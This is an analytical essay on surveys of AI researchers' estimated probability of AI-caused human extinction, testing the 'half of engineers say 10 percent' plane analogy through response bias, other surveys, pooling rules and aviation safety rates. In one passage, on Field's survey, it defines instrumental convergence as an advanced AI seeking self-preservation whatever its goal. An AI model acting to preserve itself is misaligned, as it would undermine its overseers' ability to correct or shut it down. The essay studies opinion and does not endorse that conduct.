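Some recipients could have recognized the survey from its invitation. The email named some of the researchers and their institutions and linked to earlier surveys, and by October 2023 the 2022 survey was well known, partly because of Harris and Raskin. In her *FAQ* for AI Impacts, Grace argues that few people are likely to have recognized it. The linked pages didn't give extinction much prominence. In 2022 she had also tried invitations under different names and logos, including those of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group known for its fears about AI, and saw no consistent effect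 on the response rate. She admits that this "was not a careful scientific experiment." The 2016 survey provides better evidence, because AI Impacts was almost unknown then. Its response rate was somewhat higher, and the median probability given for an extremely bad outcome was the same 5 percent.

Payment should also reduce bias, because it gives people with no interest in the subject a reason to take part. AI Impacts usually offered people money to take the 2022 survey, $50 in the last round, according to its *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* In 2023 it first ran a trial, offering $50 to one randomly chosen group of about 1,000 people and nothing to another. The group offered money replied at a substantially higher rate, so AI Impacts offered everyone $50 to fill in the questionnaire, which took about 16 minutes. It also sent at least four reminders.

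### Who left early?

Some people leave a survey once they see what it is about. In 2023, 2,778 people answered the questionnaire and another 492 opened it without answering anything. Those 492 could see at most three pages before the software required an answer, and only the third page mentioned extinction. Even if all of them had left because they thought the danger was nonsense, counting them would lower the 38 percent on the outcomes question only to about 32 percent.

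About 95 percent of the people who started the 2023 survey finished it, and they skipped few questions. Grace calculates that even if the 5 percent who left and another 5 percent who skipped the extinction question were the least worried people, the median answer to that question would still be 5 percent.

That defense is weaker for the 2022 survey behind the plane analogy. Grace and colleagues report that only 536 of its 738 respondents, or 73 percent, finished it. About a quarter did not answer the outcomes question. If all of them would have said less than 10 percent, the talk's "half" would have been 36 percent on that question. The control question came even later in the questionnaire.

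Comparing the two years suggests that people dropping out of the 2022 survey did little to bias its results. If many of those who dropped out had been unworried, answers to the extinction questions should have been lower in 2023, when nearly everyone finished, but they weren't. This isn't conclusive, because ChatGPT appeared between the two surveys and may have made researchers more worried, which would have hidden the difference. But the simplest explanation is that people left the 2022 survey because it was long.

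### Which groups replied?

For the 2023 survey, AI Impacts compared random samples of 369 people who replied and 589 who didn't, using information it found about them online. The share of people working in industry was 61 percent as large among those who replied as among those who didn't, and the share of women was 66 percent as large. Authors with at least 1,000 citations replied at 69 percent of the average rate, and people in Asia at 84 percent.

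A group's absence skews the results only if its members would have answered differently, and most groups seem to have given similar answers. The median answer to the extinction questions was 5 percent in both industry and academia. Women, who made up about a tenth of the researchers, tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates gave a median of 10 percent, compared with 5 percent for those who had studied in Europe or North America. A balanced sample might therefore have been slightly more worried.

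The survey reached industry researchers less well than academics, which counts against the *New York Times* essay's description of the respondents as the people behind the leading AI companies. "Industry" also includes every company whose staff publish papers, so the matching medians don't show what employees of the few leading laboratories thought.

This kind of comparison also can't detect the bias that critics care about most, which is that researchers who are more worried about extinction may be more likely to reply. Two researchers of the same age, in the same country and the same sort of job, can disagree completely about extinction, and university web pages don't list their estimates of the risk.

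### Were the respondents enthusiasts?

Grace concedes that people who work on AI safety are probably more likely to take part, but argues that there are too few of them to matter. A few wrote to check that their colleagues had received an invitation. AI Impacts asked respondents how much thought they had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, and 10.3 percent chose the top answer, "a great deal," described in the questionnaire as a particular interest. Even if all of these people answered at least 10 percent to the general extinction question, removing them would lower the share of respondents who did so from 47 percent to about 41.

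Her best evidence comes from respondents who had thought about the subject "a little" or "very little," meaning that it had come up in conversation a few times at most. Their median answer to the extinction questions was still 5 percent. Someone who has barely considered a danger is unlikely to spend a quarter of an hour on a survey to warn people about it, or to boycott the survey in protest, so their answers help check for bias in both directions.

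The answers least open to suspicion of bias come from people who had hardly thought about the question, which weakens the analogy. On the plane, they would be engineers who had never looked into crashes and gave a figure when somebody asked. Respondents who had thought about the question a lot or a great deal gave a higher median, 9 percent, but they may have thought about it because they were worried.

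### How much bias could be left?

The checks make an extreme bias very unlikely, but a moderate one could remain. Suppose researchers who would answer 10 percent or more were *k* times as likely to reply as the rest. If a share *p* of the respondents gave such an answer, the true share in the field is

p / (p + k(1 − p))

| Question | Share of respondents at 10% or more | True share if k = 1.5 | If k = 2 | If k = 3 |
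|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes, 2022 | 48% | 38% | 32% | 24% |
| Outcomes, 2023 | 38% | 29% | 23% | 17% |
| Control, 2023 | 51% | 41% | 34% | 26% |

The largest difference AI Impacts found between groups, industry and academia, corresponds to a *k* of roughly 1.6. Working at a company affects how busy people are and how much $50 means to them. A private opinion about extinction should have less influence on whether they respond to an email that doesn't mention it. A *k* of 3 is therefore hard to believe, and 1.5 seems a cautious upper guess. The analogy's "half of the engineers" might then be 30 or 40 percent, which most passengers would find no more reassuring than half.

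Response bias could more easily change the median. In 2023, 58 percent of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 percent chance. If researchers with that view were only about 1.4 times as likely to respond as the others (*k* = 1.4), fewer than half of all researchers would hold it, and the median would drop below 5 percent. Grace calls it "highly implausible" that the 5 percent median comes from too many researchers strongly motivated by fear of AI, and the answers from people who had thought little about the subject support her. But a mild bias spread across ordinary respondents would be enough to change the median.

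She accepts that such a bias is hard to eliminate. One test she suggests is to pay some people much more than $50 and see whether their answers differ. The higher payment should bring in people who would otherwise have ignored the email, and if they were just as worried as everyone else, there would be little reason to suspect bias. Even if everyone responded, the other two limitations she lists would remain: the predictions are unreliable and change with the wording of the questions, and it is unclear which disasters respondents had in mind.

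### The critics in *Scientific American*

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collected objections to the 2023 survey from researchers invited to take it. One, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He thought many took the "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective," and he objected to having to assume that someone will build HLMI.

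Dietterich stayed away because of his opinions, and Grace needs to rule out that many other researchers did the same. In the 2024 round, AI Impacts gave people who didn't want to take part a link for explaining why. Only twelve out of tens of thousands did, and two of them said they disliked what such research leads to, such as campaigns to slow AI down. Grace writes that, going by this tiny poll, such people could make up something like 10 percent of those who don't reply, but she considers that unlikely. Twelve answers are too few to give a reliable percentage. Even if the figure were right, and none of these people would have answered 10 percent or more, the share giving such answers to the general extinction question would drop only from 47 percent to about 43.

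His complaint about HLMI applies only to some of the questions. The three extinction questions don't assume that anyone will build it, and respondents gave higher answers to them than to the outcomes question, which does assume it. His broader charge, that the survey's emphasis suggests there is something to fear, is harder to dismiss. AI Impacts did ask half of the respondents about everyday harms such as misinformation and inequality before mentioning extinction. But everyone was asked about extinction, and being asked for a probability may make an event seem more likely.

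Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and regretted it. He called the questions "baseless speculation about human extinction" because they don't explain how AI would cause it, what the AI could do, or when. He is right that these details are missing, and this limits what the numbers mean. An aircraft engineer who gives a 10 percent chance of a crash can normally point to the faulty part, but the respondents didn't have to say how AI would cause extinction. Van Erven also fears that talk of extinction distracts from more urgent problems. Grace told the magazine that it is worth having "at least one survey" on whether researchers believe in the danger, and that the various concerns together are a reason for care. Her respondents seem to agree with both of them. When AI Impacts asked about eleven possible harms over the next thirty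 years, the spread of false information worried the most people, with 86 percent finding it substantially or extremely concerning.

Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face (not the Melanie Mitchell who fact-checked the 2022 figure), criticized AI Impacts for leaving out FAccT and AIES, the leading conferences on AI and ethics. The omission doesn't bias a survey of people who publish at the six chosen venues, but it narrows the meaning of "AI researchers." That is defensible for the plane analogy, in which the engineers are the people who build the plane, but less so when the survey is quoted as the verdict of experts on AI's dangers, since researchers who study AI's harms are an obvious group to ask.

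Mitchell had also ignored her own invitation, as she does most emails from strangers asking her to do more work. She suspected that the people who do reply are those with emptier inboxes, "so more junior people." The figure for highly cited authors shows that she was right about who replies, but their opinions were about the same as those of respondents overall. Among authors with at least 1,000 citations, 59 percent gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 percent chance, compared with 58 percent of all respondents. The share was only 48 percent among people with at least 20 years in their field, which gives her argument a little more support. Grace and colleagues conclude that seniority made little difference. They don't give the number of people in each group, so the ten-point gap could be chance, but readers might reasonably want to know that the most experienced researchers were somewhat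 less worried.

The last objection is that much of AI Impacts' funding comes from organizations linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources and has made AI risk one of its main causes. One of these organizations, Open Philanthropy, helped fund the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Grace replies in the *FAQ* that this kind of work is easy to fund, so she has little reason to please anyone. She adds that a lot of the money went to respondents, and that it would be odd to spend $100,000 on reducing bias only to reintroduce it to please funders. She also told Scientific American that she had written one of the best pieces arguing against the idea that AI will drive humanity extinct.

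Funders can't change how the 2,778 respondents answer, and AI Impacts has published the anonymized answers so anyone can recalculate the results. But funders may well influence which questions get asked. A group with other backers might have used the survey's 16 minutes to ask about jobs or surveillance instead, and there would then have been no extinction figure for the plane-crash analogy.

### The missing 2024 round

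AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024. Grace wrote in the October 2025 *FAQ* that the results were "coming soon," but as of 6 December 2026 the group does not appear to have published them. The newest available answers are therefore from October 2023, seven months after GPT-4's release.

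## Do other surveys and other wordings give the same risk?

Other groups that asked AI researchers for a probability got medians of 2 or 3 percent, somewhat below AI Impacts' usual 5 percent. The claim that half of researchers say 10 percent or more comes only from AI Impacts' surveys. Changing the respondents or the form of the question can change the answer much more, to around 50 percent in one case and one in 30 million in another.

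### A similar question in 2019

A 2019 survey comes closest to repeating AI Impacts' work. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) report that they emailed all 2,652 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML in 2018 and recontacted those who had answered the 2016 survey. They asked the outcomes question with the same five possibilities. Among the 373 people who answered it, the median probability was 2 percent for an extremely bad outcome and 20 percent for an extremely good one.

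So fewer than half of these researchers put the risk at 10 percent or more. If Harris and Raskin had used this survey, the plane in their analogy would have had a 2 percent chance of crashing.

It isn't clear why the 2019 figure was lower. AI Impacts got a median of 5 percent on this question in 2016, 2022 and 2023, so 2019 looks like the exception. The definition of HLMI may be one reason. Most of the 2019 respondents were asked about machines that could do over 90 percent of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. AI Impacts' definition covers every task, and a less capable machine should be less dangerous. But Zhang and colleagues kept the old definition for the people first surveyed in 2016, and found no significant difference between the two groups' overall outlook.

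That outlook had also barely changed since 2016. On a scale where 0 is neutral and 1 is "on balance good," the average expectation was 0.52 in 2016 and 0.59 in 2019, a difference that chance could explain. The lower median for the worst outcome is probably just another jump between round numbers.

Zhang and Grace had both worked on the 2016 survey, and their teams asked the same kind of people much the same question. Their results therefore can't show whether a different method would give a different answer.

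### "What one thing most worries you about AI?"

A team at University College London asked researchers about their worries without mentioning probabilities. In June and July 2024, they emailed 99,516 people picked at random from researchers who had recently written AI preprints (papers posted online before a journal reviews them). O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, analyzed 4,260 responses. Of the respondents, 3,718 wrote an answer to the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and the team sorted the answers into categories by hand.

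Only 3.4 percent, or about 126 people, named existential risk. Malicious use came first at 10.6 percent, followed by misuse (9.9), misinformation (8.8) and the effect on jobs (7.1). O'Donovan and colleagues see this as a corrective to the attention extinction gets in the media and in policy.

This 3 percent is a share of people, while AI Impacts' 5 percent is a probability that a typical person gave, so the two can't be compared directly. Suppose each of 100 researchers sees a 10 percent chance that AI causes extinction and a 99 percent chance that it fills the next election with fake videos. All 100 could truthfully name the fake videos as their main worry. The UCL team would then report that nobody was most worried about extinction, even though Harris could report that every engineer gave the plane a 10 percent chance of crashing.

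This pattern is milder in the 2023 survey, where false information was the most common worry. A question that allows only one worry also doesn't record a person's second choice, so someone who ranks extinction just behind misinformation counts the same as someone who thinks the risk of extinction is nonsense.

Still, the UCL result fits the analogy poorly. Engineers who believed that a plane had a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone on board would name that as their main worry. Many researchers don't seem to treat their own percentage the way a passenger would treat the odds of a crash. Perhaps they think the catastrophe is far off, or expect somebody to prevent it, or had never put a number on it until AI Impacts asked them to.

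The figure of 3.4 percent also depends on how the team drew its categories. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, writes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that it "doesn't tell the full story." She points out that a larger group, another 4.0 percent, worried about controlling advanced AI or aligning it with human values. A further 1.0 percent went under "disempowerment," including a respondent who feared the "eventual disempowerment of humans." AI Impacts' extinction questions would count that outcome if it was severe and permanent. Adding the people who mentioned superintelligent or sentient AI (2.0 percent) and unspecified safety fears (1.6 percent) brings the total to 12 percent. That is an upper limit, since one answer could go into as many as three categories and not all of these people had a catastrophe in mind.

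Each team has criticized the other's method. In the *FAQ* for AI Impacts, Grace says that the UCL survey was worse in most relevant ways, citing its response rate of 4 percent against 15 percent for her own. The comparison is a little unfair because her rate includes anyone who answered at least one question, while the rate she gives for UCL includes only the responses left after the team's exclusions. The UCL team puts its own rate at 7.6 percent, counting everyone who started. Even so, AI Impacts had about twice the response rate, and the UCL team, which offered no payment, says it assumes some self-selection.

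O'Donovan and colleagues object that AI Impacts treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future, and that asking for a probability hides how uncertain they are. Their objection is a good reason not to read the percentages as forecasts. But the UCL survey asked an open question about worries, which can't show how likely researchers think extinction is, so it doesn't replace the AI Impacts figure.

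Only 9 percent of the UCL respondents thought the risks of AI outweigh the benefits. But according to the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), the researchers considered it more important for society to debate the risks than the benefits.

### Agreeing that there is a danger

Severin Field instead asked experts whether they agreed with nine statements. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, he emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, and got 111 responses. Seventy-seven percent agreed that "technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks." Forty-three percent agreed that such risks are "generally overstated," and 42 percent agreed that artificial general intelligence is too far away to worry about.

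The first two figures add up to 120 percent, so if everyone rated both statements, at least a fifth of the respondents agreed with both. Someone can consistently think that the danger deserves attention and that its loudest advocates exaggerate it. A journalist who reported only one of the answers could make experts seem either alarmed or tired of the alarm.

Field also asked what people knew about AI safety. Sixty-three percent had at most heard of *instrumental convergence*, the idea that an advanced AI would seek things like self-preservation whatever its final goal. People who knew the term were somewhat less likely to call the risks overstated. He suspects that skeptics haven't read the arguments, but it could also be that people who are already worried read more about AI safety. The correlation is weak (−0.23), and about 9 percent of his sample were safety researchers, many of whom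 he reached through a fellowship on the subject.

### A lower bar for catastrophe

Some recent figures support the plane analogy less than they appear to, because of how the survey behind them defines its terms. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a late-2025 survey that asked 272 experts how much harm each of 24 kinds of AI risk would do over the next five years. The survey used the *Delphi method*, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after reading other people's reasons. Assuming governments and companies take no new precautions, the experts' average estimate of the chance of a catastrophic outcome was at least 10 percent for 18 of the 24 risks. The highest average, 21.5 percent, was for AI with dangerous capabilities such as designing weapons or deceiving people.

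"Catastrophic" here meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. A million deaths would be horrifying, but that is about one person in 8,000, and a single bad hurricane can cause $100 billion in damage. An expert could put the chance of such an outcome at 20 percent and the chance of extinction at one in a thousand without contradiction. The panel's estimate is therefore more like the chance of a terrible plane crash somewhere in the world than the chance that the plane in the talk, which has all of humanity on board, will crash.

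### Experts and superforecasters

Most survey respondents give a number within seconds and never have to defend it. The Forecasting Research Institute wanted to see what happens when people argue about their numbers for months. Its *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a four-stage tournament held in 2022 with 169 participants. The tournament rewarded accurate forecasts and explanations that helped others forecast well. About half the participants were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics or climate change. The rest were *superforecasters*, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions about near-term events.

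The AI experts and superforecasters estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median was 3 percent among the experts and 0.38 percent, or about one in 260, among the superforecasters. The experts' median was thus about eight times as high. Both groups considered a narrower event than AI Impacts' respondents did, since their question had a deadline and did not include disempowerment.

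The organizers expected months of debate to bring the two groups closer to agreement, but neither changed its views much. Some participants later blamed the format, which relied on written comments, and said they were putting in less effort by the time the groups met. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

The experts were not a random sample either. The organizers recruited partly through blogs and Twitter, and only 32 of the experts specialized in AI. About 42 percent of all the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters, which may explain part of the gap between the two groups' estimates.

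The superforecasters' record is for short-range questions, so it is only a limited reason to prefer their estimate. When the institute checked 38 of the tournament's own short-range forecasts in 2025, the two groups had done about equally well. Both had underestimated how fast AI would progress, which is some reason to distrust the superforecasters' low figure, though faster progress doesn't have to mean more danger.

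There is also reason to doubt the experts, because the participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and they overestimated how worried other people were. They may have been less careful with forecasts that nobody could soon prove wrong. The tournament therefore doesn't settle which group to believe, and anyone told the risk is 3 percent should know that another well-qualified group put it at less than half a percent.

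Within the groups, people disagreed even more. By one calculation from the tournament's data, which leaves out the seven people who answered exactly zero, the middle 90 percent of answers ran from about one in a million to 37 percent. titotal's *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* describes a survey of AI experts about extinction within five years, with answers from one in 100 billion to one in ten. When answers vary this much, most people in a group may think the group's median is badly wrong.

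Users of the public forecasting website Metaculus give estimates close to those of the tournament's AI experts. The current version of *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that in March 2026 they put the chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5 percent, with AI contributing about 3 percentage points of that. Metaculus users are volunteers who choose which questions to answer, so they aren't a sample of any profession.

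### One in 30 million

The institute also surveyed the public and found the largest effect of wording in any of this research. It first asked 912 college graduates to give the risk as a percentage. Their median answer was 2 percent for extinction caused by AI by 2100 and 5 percent for extinction from any cause.

In a follow-up, the institute showed people from the same sample ten examples of probabilities, many of them tiny. The examples included the chance that a coin lands tails (1 in 2), the lifetime chance of dying from lightning (1 in 300,000), and the chance that a random newborn becomes president of the United States (1 in 10 million). It then asked them to fill in the X in "1-in-X" for each disaster. The median for extinction caused by AI fell to 1 in 30 million.

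Two percent is 1 in 50. A risk of 1 in 30 million is 600,000 times smaller, a difference of nearly six *orders of magnitude*, or factors of ten. Nobody would board a plane with the first risk, but a plane with the second is about as safe as an ordinary airline flight.

The obvious explanation is *anchoring*, the tendency to stay close to numbers one has just seen. Someone who has to give a percentage thinks of whole numbers from 0 to 100, and 2 already feels low. Someone who has just read about lightning has much smaller numbers in mind. But the examples may have pulled people's answers down just as the percentage scale had pulled them up. The institute also changed both the format and the examples at once, so it is unclear which mattered more. A better test would add a group that gives percentages after reading about lightning, and another that fills in "1-in-X" after reading only about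 coins and dice.

If AI researchers think the same way, their 5 percent could mean little more than "unlikely." Grace doesn't believe this, for several reasons she gives in the *FAQ*. Someone whose real estimate was 0.0001 percent, but who felt obliged to write a whole number, would write 0 or 1, not 5. Many respondents gave 10 percent or 50 percent, which would be strange answers from people trying to express a minuscule risk. She knows of only one experiment that found the effect, and even if the effect is real, the smaller numbers aren't necessarily more reliable. Finally, if the effect were at work, researchers who had thought a lot about the subject should have come across other rare events and lowered their estimates, but they gave similar or slightly higher answers.

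Her point about whole numbers applies only to people who have a tiny number in mind and round it. Somebody with no number in mind might still write 5 because it sounds small. The last point is somewhat better evidence. Her reply makes it unlikely that researchers' answers are wrong by a factor of 600,000, but it doesn't rule out a factor of five or ten, which would turn a 5 percent median into 1 percent or less. AI Impacts could test this fairly cheaply by giving a random part of its next sample the "1-in-X" version.

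### Asking people who came because they were worried

Two surveys from early 2026 got much higher answers, mainly because of who took them. In February, the organizers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders in AI safety and related fields, asked attendees, "What is the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100?" Among the 59 people who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25 percent and the mean 34 percent.

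The question covers more than AI, and some respondents read "disempowerment" in a way that made it compatible with a good future. One put extinction itself below 10 percent. Answers ranged from 5 to 95 percent, so the least worried respondent at the summit gave the same answer as the median researcher in AI Impacts' surveys. This clearly shows the effect of selection, because people who think the danger is negligible don't build careers around preventing it, and the organizers don't invite them.

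The second group was the audience at a public lecture at Harvard on 11 March by Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares and the moderator, Greg Kestin, report the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. They compared the answers of 89 people to AI Impacts' general extinction question before and after the event. The median answer rose from the 40 to 60 percent range to the 60 to 80 percent range.

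Selection explains only part of the gap between this audience's answers and AI Impacts' 5 percent. Kestin and Soares told people to assume that AI companies "proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention," which removes some of the ways a catastrophe might be avoided. They also replaced the blank box with seven ranges, five of which were entirely above 20 percent. Given the results of the lightning experiment, the ranges probably affected the answers.

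They also asked a question that other pollsters had already used, which separates the effect of who answered from the effect of wording. The question was whether "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority." About 40 percent of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed in 2024, and 70 percent of 1,001 American voters agreed in July 2023. Among the people who came to hear Soares, 93 percent agreed before he spoke. Some of the difference could come from the passage of time, but a talk about human extinction mostly attracts people who think the subject is important.

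The talk had the largest effect on newcomers. Of the 15 people who knew only a little about the topic, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. These groups are tiny, but the results suggest that a first encounter with the argument can change people's estimates a lot, which is presumably what Harris and Raskin hoped for when they used the plane analogy.

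### Asking the machines

In November 2026, Kauk asked 241 language models from 33 developers the general extinction question (*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, 2026). The median answer was 10 percent. Ninety percent of the models answered between 3.5 and 15.8 percent, while the same share of AI Impacts' human respondents answered between 0 and 70 percent.

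The agreement doesn't reflect 241 separate opinions, because developers train their models on much of the same text, which includes published surveys and probably many retellings of the plane analogy. In 18 percent of the explanations, the models referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. Developers also shape how their models talk about such subjects. The 10 percent therefore shouldn't count as new evidence.

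Figures rose with the model's price, from about 7 percent for the cheapest to 13 percent for the most expensive. Kauk leaves open whether the stronger models' answers reflect information about their own abilities or better recall of what people have written.

### The answers side by side

| Survey | Who answered, and when | What they estimated or named | Number of answers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
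| Zhang and colleagues | NeurIPS and ICML authors, 2019–20 | Chance that the long-run effect of HLMI is "extremely bad" | 373 | Median 2% |
| The 2023 survey, for comparison | Authors from six venues, 2023 | Chance that AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | Median 5% |
| O’Donovan and colleagues | Authors of AI preprints, 2024 | The one thing about AI that worries them most | 3,718 | 3.4% named existential risk |
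| Field's survey | AI experts, published 2025 | Whether researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 111 | 77% agreed |
| Saeri and colleagues | Experts on AI and its risks, late 2025 | Chance of, for example, a million deaths within five years, for each of 24 risks | 272 | Mean of 10% or more for 18 risks |
| Persuasion tournament | AI experts and superforecasters, 2022 | Chance that AI causes extinction by 2100 | 169 participants, including other experts | Medians 3% and 0.38% |
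| The tournament's public survey | College graduates, published 2023 | The same, first as a percentage and then as "1-in-X" | 912 in the first round | Medians 2% and 1 in 30 million |
| Summit on Existential Security | Leaders in AI safety and related fields, February 2026 | Chance of extinction or disempowerment before 2100, from any cause | 59 | Median 25% |
| Harvard event | Lecture audience, March 2026 | Chance of extinction or disempowerment if AI companies proceed unimpeded | 89 | Median 40–60% before, 60–80% after |
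| Kauk | Language models, November 2026 | The same question as in the 2023 survey | 241 models | Median 10% |

Two results are fairly stable across surveys. AI researchers who have to give a percentage for the risk typically choose a low one that is well above zero, with medians from 2 to 10 percent depending on the year and the question. When they can name any worry, few name extinction.

The estimated risk changes with how catastrophe is defined and who is asked, and perhaps drastically with the format of the answer. The claim that many AI researchers see a chance of a few percent therefore has broader support than the claim that half of them see a chance of at least 10 percent.

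## If half the engineers say 10 percent, how likely is a crash?

The plane analogy only includes what half of the engineers think, so a passenger who wants a single probability of a crash also needs the other half's answers. If exactly half say 10 percent or more, Harris's question is consistent with an average as low as 5 percent or as high as nearly 55 percent. The average is 5 percent if that half all say exactly 10 and everyone else says 0. It is nearly 55 percent if that half are all certain of a crash and everyone else says just under 10.

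AI Impacts published enough about the outcomes question to narrow this range. Here are 25 invented answers that roughly match its 2022 results:

| Chance of a crash | 0% | 1% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 40% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of engineers | 6 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Twelve of the 25 engineers (48 percent) say at least 10 percent, as in the survey, and six say zero. The median is 5 percent, and the answers add up to 353, so the mean is 14.1 percent. A flat "10 percent" describes neither the twelve worried engineers, who average 27.5 percent, nor the other thirteen, who average less than 2 percent. The analogy hides this difference, though the real answers may have a different spread.

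### Three ways to get one number

Combining several people's probabilities into one is called *pooling*. The mean and the median are two ways to do it. A third, popular among forecasters, uses *odds*, which compare the chance that something happens with the chance that it doesn't. A probability of 10 percent is odds of 1 to 9, or 0.11. To find the *geometric mean of odds* for *n* people, multiply all their odds together and take the *n*th root:

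pooled odds = (odds₁ × odds₂ × … × oddsₙ)^(1/n)

pooled probability = pooled odds / (1 + pooled odds)

A single answer of 0 would make the pooled risk zero, whatever the other engineers said. Replacing the six zeros with 0.1 percent gives pooled odds of about 0.04, or a probability of 3.8 percent.

| Rule | Crash risk | When it makes sense |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 14.1% | One engineer is right, and the passenger can't tell which |
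| Median | 5% | Some of the extreme answers are careless or insincere |
| Geometric mean of odds | 3.8% | Every answer is a considered judgment that carries some evidence |

The mean suits a passenger who picks an engineer at random and believes whatever that engineer says. The forum post *Average probabilities, not log odds* defends it with the case of someone who knows nothing about a subject and hears 1 percent from one expert and 10 percent from another. The mean is 5.5 percent, while the geometric mean of odds is 3.2 percent. People who favor the mean are often thinking of decisions like boarding, where a modest chance that the pessimist is right can be reason enough to stay off. But a few people can move the mean a long way. In the invented set, the engineer who says 90 percent contributes 3.6 of the mean's 14.1 percentage points.

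The geometric mean of odds handles new evidence better than the mean of the probabilities. If an inspector finds a crack of a kind that is twice as common on planes that go on to crash as on planes that don't, every engineer should double their odds of a crash. The pooled odds then double too, so the engineers get the same result whether they pool their answers before or after hearing about the crack. With the mean, averaging first and then doubling the odds gives 24.7 percent, but doubling each engineer's odds first and then averaging gives 20.4 percent.

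Baccelli and Stewart (2023), in *Support for Geometric Pooling*, asked when a pooling rule gives the same answer as treating everyone's opinions as evidence and applying probability theory. If everyone starts from the same beliefs, averaging can't do this except in trivial cases, but geometric pooling sometimes can. AI researchers probably don't start from the same beliefs about extinction, so this result only mildly supports using geometric pooling here.

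Geometric pooling also depends heavily on the number substituted for zero. Counting the six zeros as 0.01 percent instead of 0.1 percent lowers the pooled risk from 3.8 to 2.2 percent, and counting them as one in a million lowers it to 0.75 percent. Someone who types 0 into a survey box probably means "negligible" and hasn't chosen among these values.

The median avoids both problems because nobody can move it far by exaggerating. That also makes it a poor guide for the passenger. If all twelve worried engineers changed their answers to 100 percent, the median would still be 5 percent.

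The mean is probably the best of the three for deciding whether to board, because it reflects how worried the worried engineers are. It is also higher than the 10 percent in the talk. But using it assumes that the people who gave high figures had some basis for them.

All three rules assume that every engineer is judging the whole plane. At a real aircraft company, one engineer knows the engines and another the landing gear, and the risks from each part accumulate. If each of the 25 engineers had instead estimated the chance that their own part would bring down the plane, and the parts failed independently, the chance of a crash would be 99.6 percent. AI Impacts asked everyone about the overall outcome, so this calculation doesn't apply to its survey, but it is close to how aviation regulators think about safety.

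### What aviation tolerates

Arnold Barnett, a professor at MIT, measures the safety of flying in deaths per boarding, because that is a passenger's chance of dying on a flight. According to MIT News' *Study: Flying keeps getting safer*, he and Jan Reig Torra found one death per 13.7 million boardings worldwide in 2018–2022, compared with one per 350,000 in 1968–1977. In the two safer of their three groups of countries, which include the United States, the European Union, China and India, the 2018–2022 risk was about one in 80 million.

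IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, has more recent figures. Its "fatality risk" counts a crash that kills half the people on board as half an accident. This risk averaged 0.12 per million flights in 2021–2025, or one in 8.3 million. It rose to 0.17 in 2025, mainly because of a few deadly crashes such as Air India 171.

The US Federal Aviation Administration also sets a target for new designs. Its guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), covers system failures that would kill several people, usually with the loss of the plane. Each such *catastrophic failure condition* should have a probability of around one in a billion or less per flight hour, and no single failure may cause one.

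The International Federation of Airworthiness explains the one-in-a-billion figure. Aircraft systems caused about a tenth of accidents, or four per 10 million flight hours, and the safety objective was to get this below one per 10 million. Assuming that a large aircraft has 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident, each is allowed a hundredth of that total, or one per billion flight hours.

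| Benchmark | Risk | 10% is higher by a factor of | 1% is higher by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths per boarding, worldwide, 2018–2022 | 1 in 13.7 million | 1.4 million | 140,000 |
| Deaths per boarding, safer countries, 2018–2022 | 1 in 80 million | 8 million | 800,000 |
| Fatality risk per flight, 2021–2025 | 1 in 8.3 million | 830,000 | 83,000 |
| Design objective for all systems, two-hour flight | 1 in 5 million | 500,000 | 50,000 |

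Airlines operated 38.7 million flights in 2025, or about 106,000 a day. If 1 percent of them had crashed, there would have been more than a thousand crashes a day. There were actually eight fatal accidents all year. So the choice of pooling rule makes no difference to someone deciding whether to board a real plane, since they would refuse at 3.8 percent as well as at 14 percent.

These comparisons are unfair to AI in one respect, because they compare the risk of a single flight with the risk over a technology's whole future. If a researcher's 10 percent is spread evenly over a century, it comes to about 1.2 in 10 million per hour, almost the same as the maximum risk set by the design objective for a new airliner's systems.

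At the accident rate the design objective allows, someone who spent a hundred years in the air would have an 8 percent chance of being in a fatal accident caused by the plane's systems. Regulators can accept that rate because each passenger is exposed to it for only a few hours at a time, and because a crash destroys one plane out of thousands. Humanity would be exposed to the risk from AI the whole time and could not recover from extinction. A 10 percent chance of extinction is so alarming mostly because of the size of the loss, but the comparison with a single flight makes the rate alone seem outrageous.

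### Did the engineers build the plane?

Harris described the people in the survey as the engineers who built the plane. An engineer who worked on an aircraft has seen its test results and knows which parts gave trouble. The respondents had published machine-learning papers, but most had no part in building the leading AI systems. They were more like aeronautics researchers asked about an airliner that another company plans to build. Their opinions are worth having, but few of them have seen the AI companies' plans.

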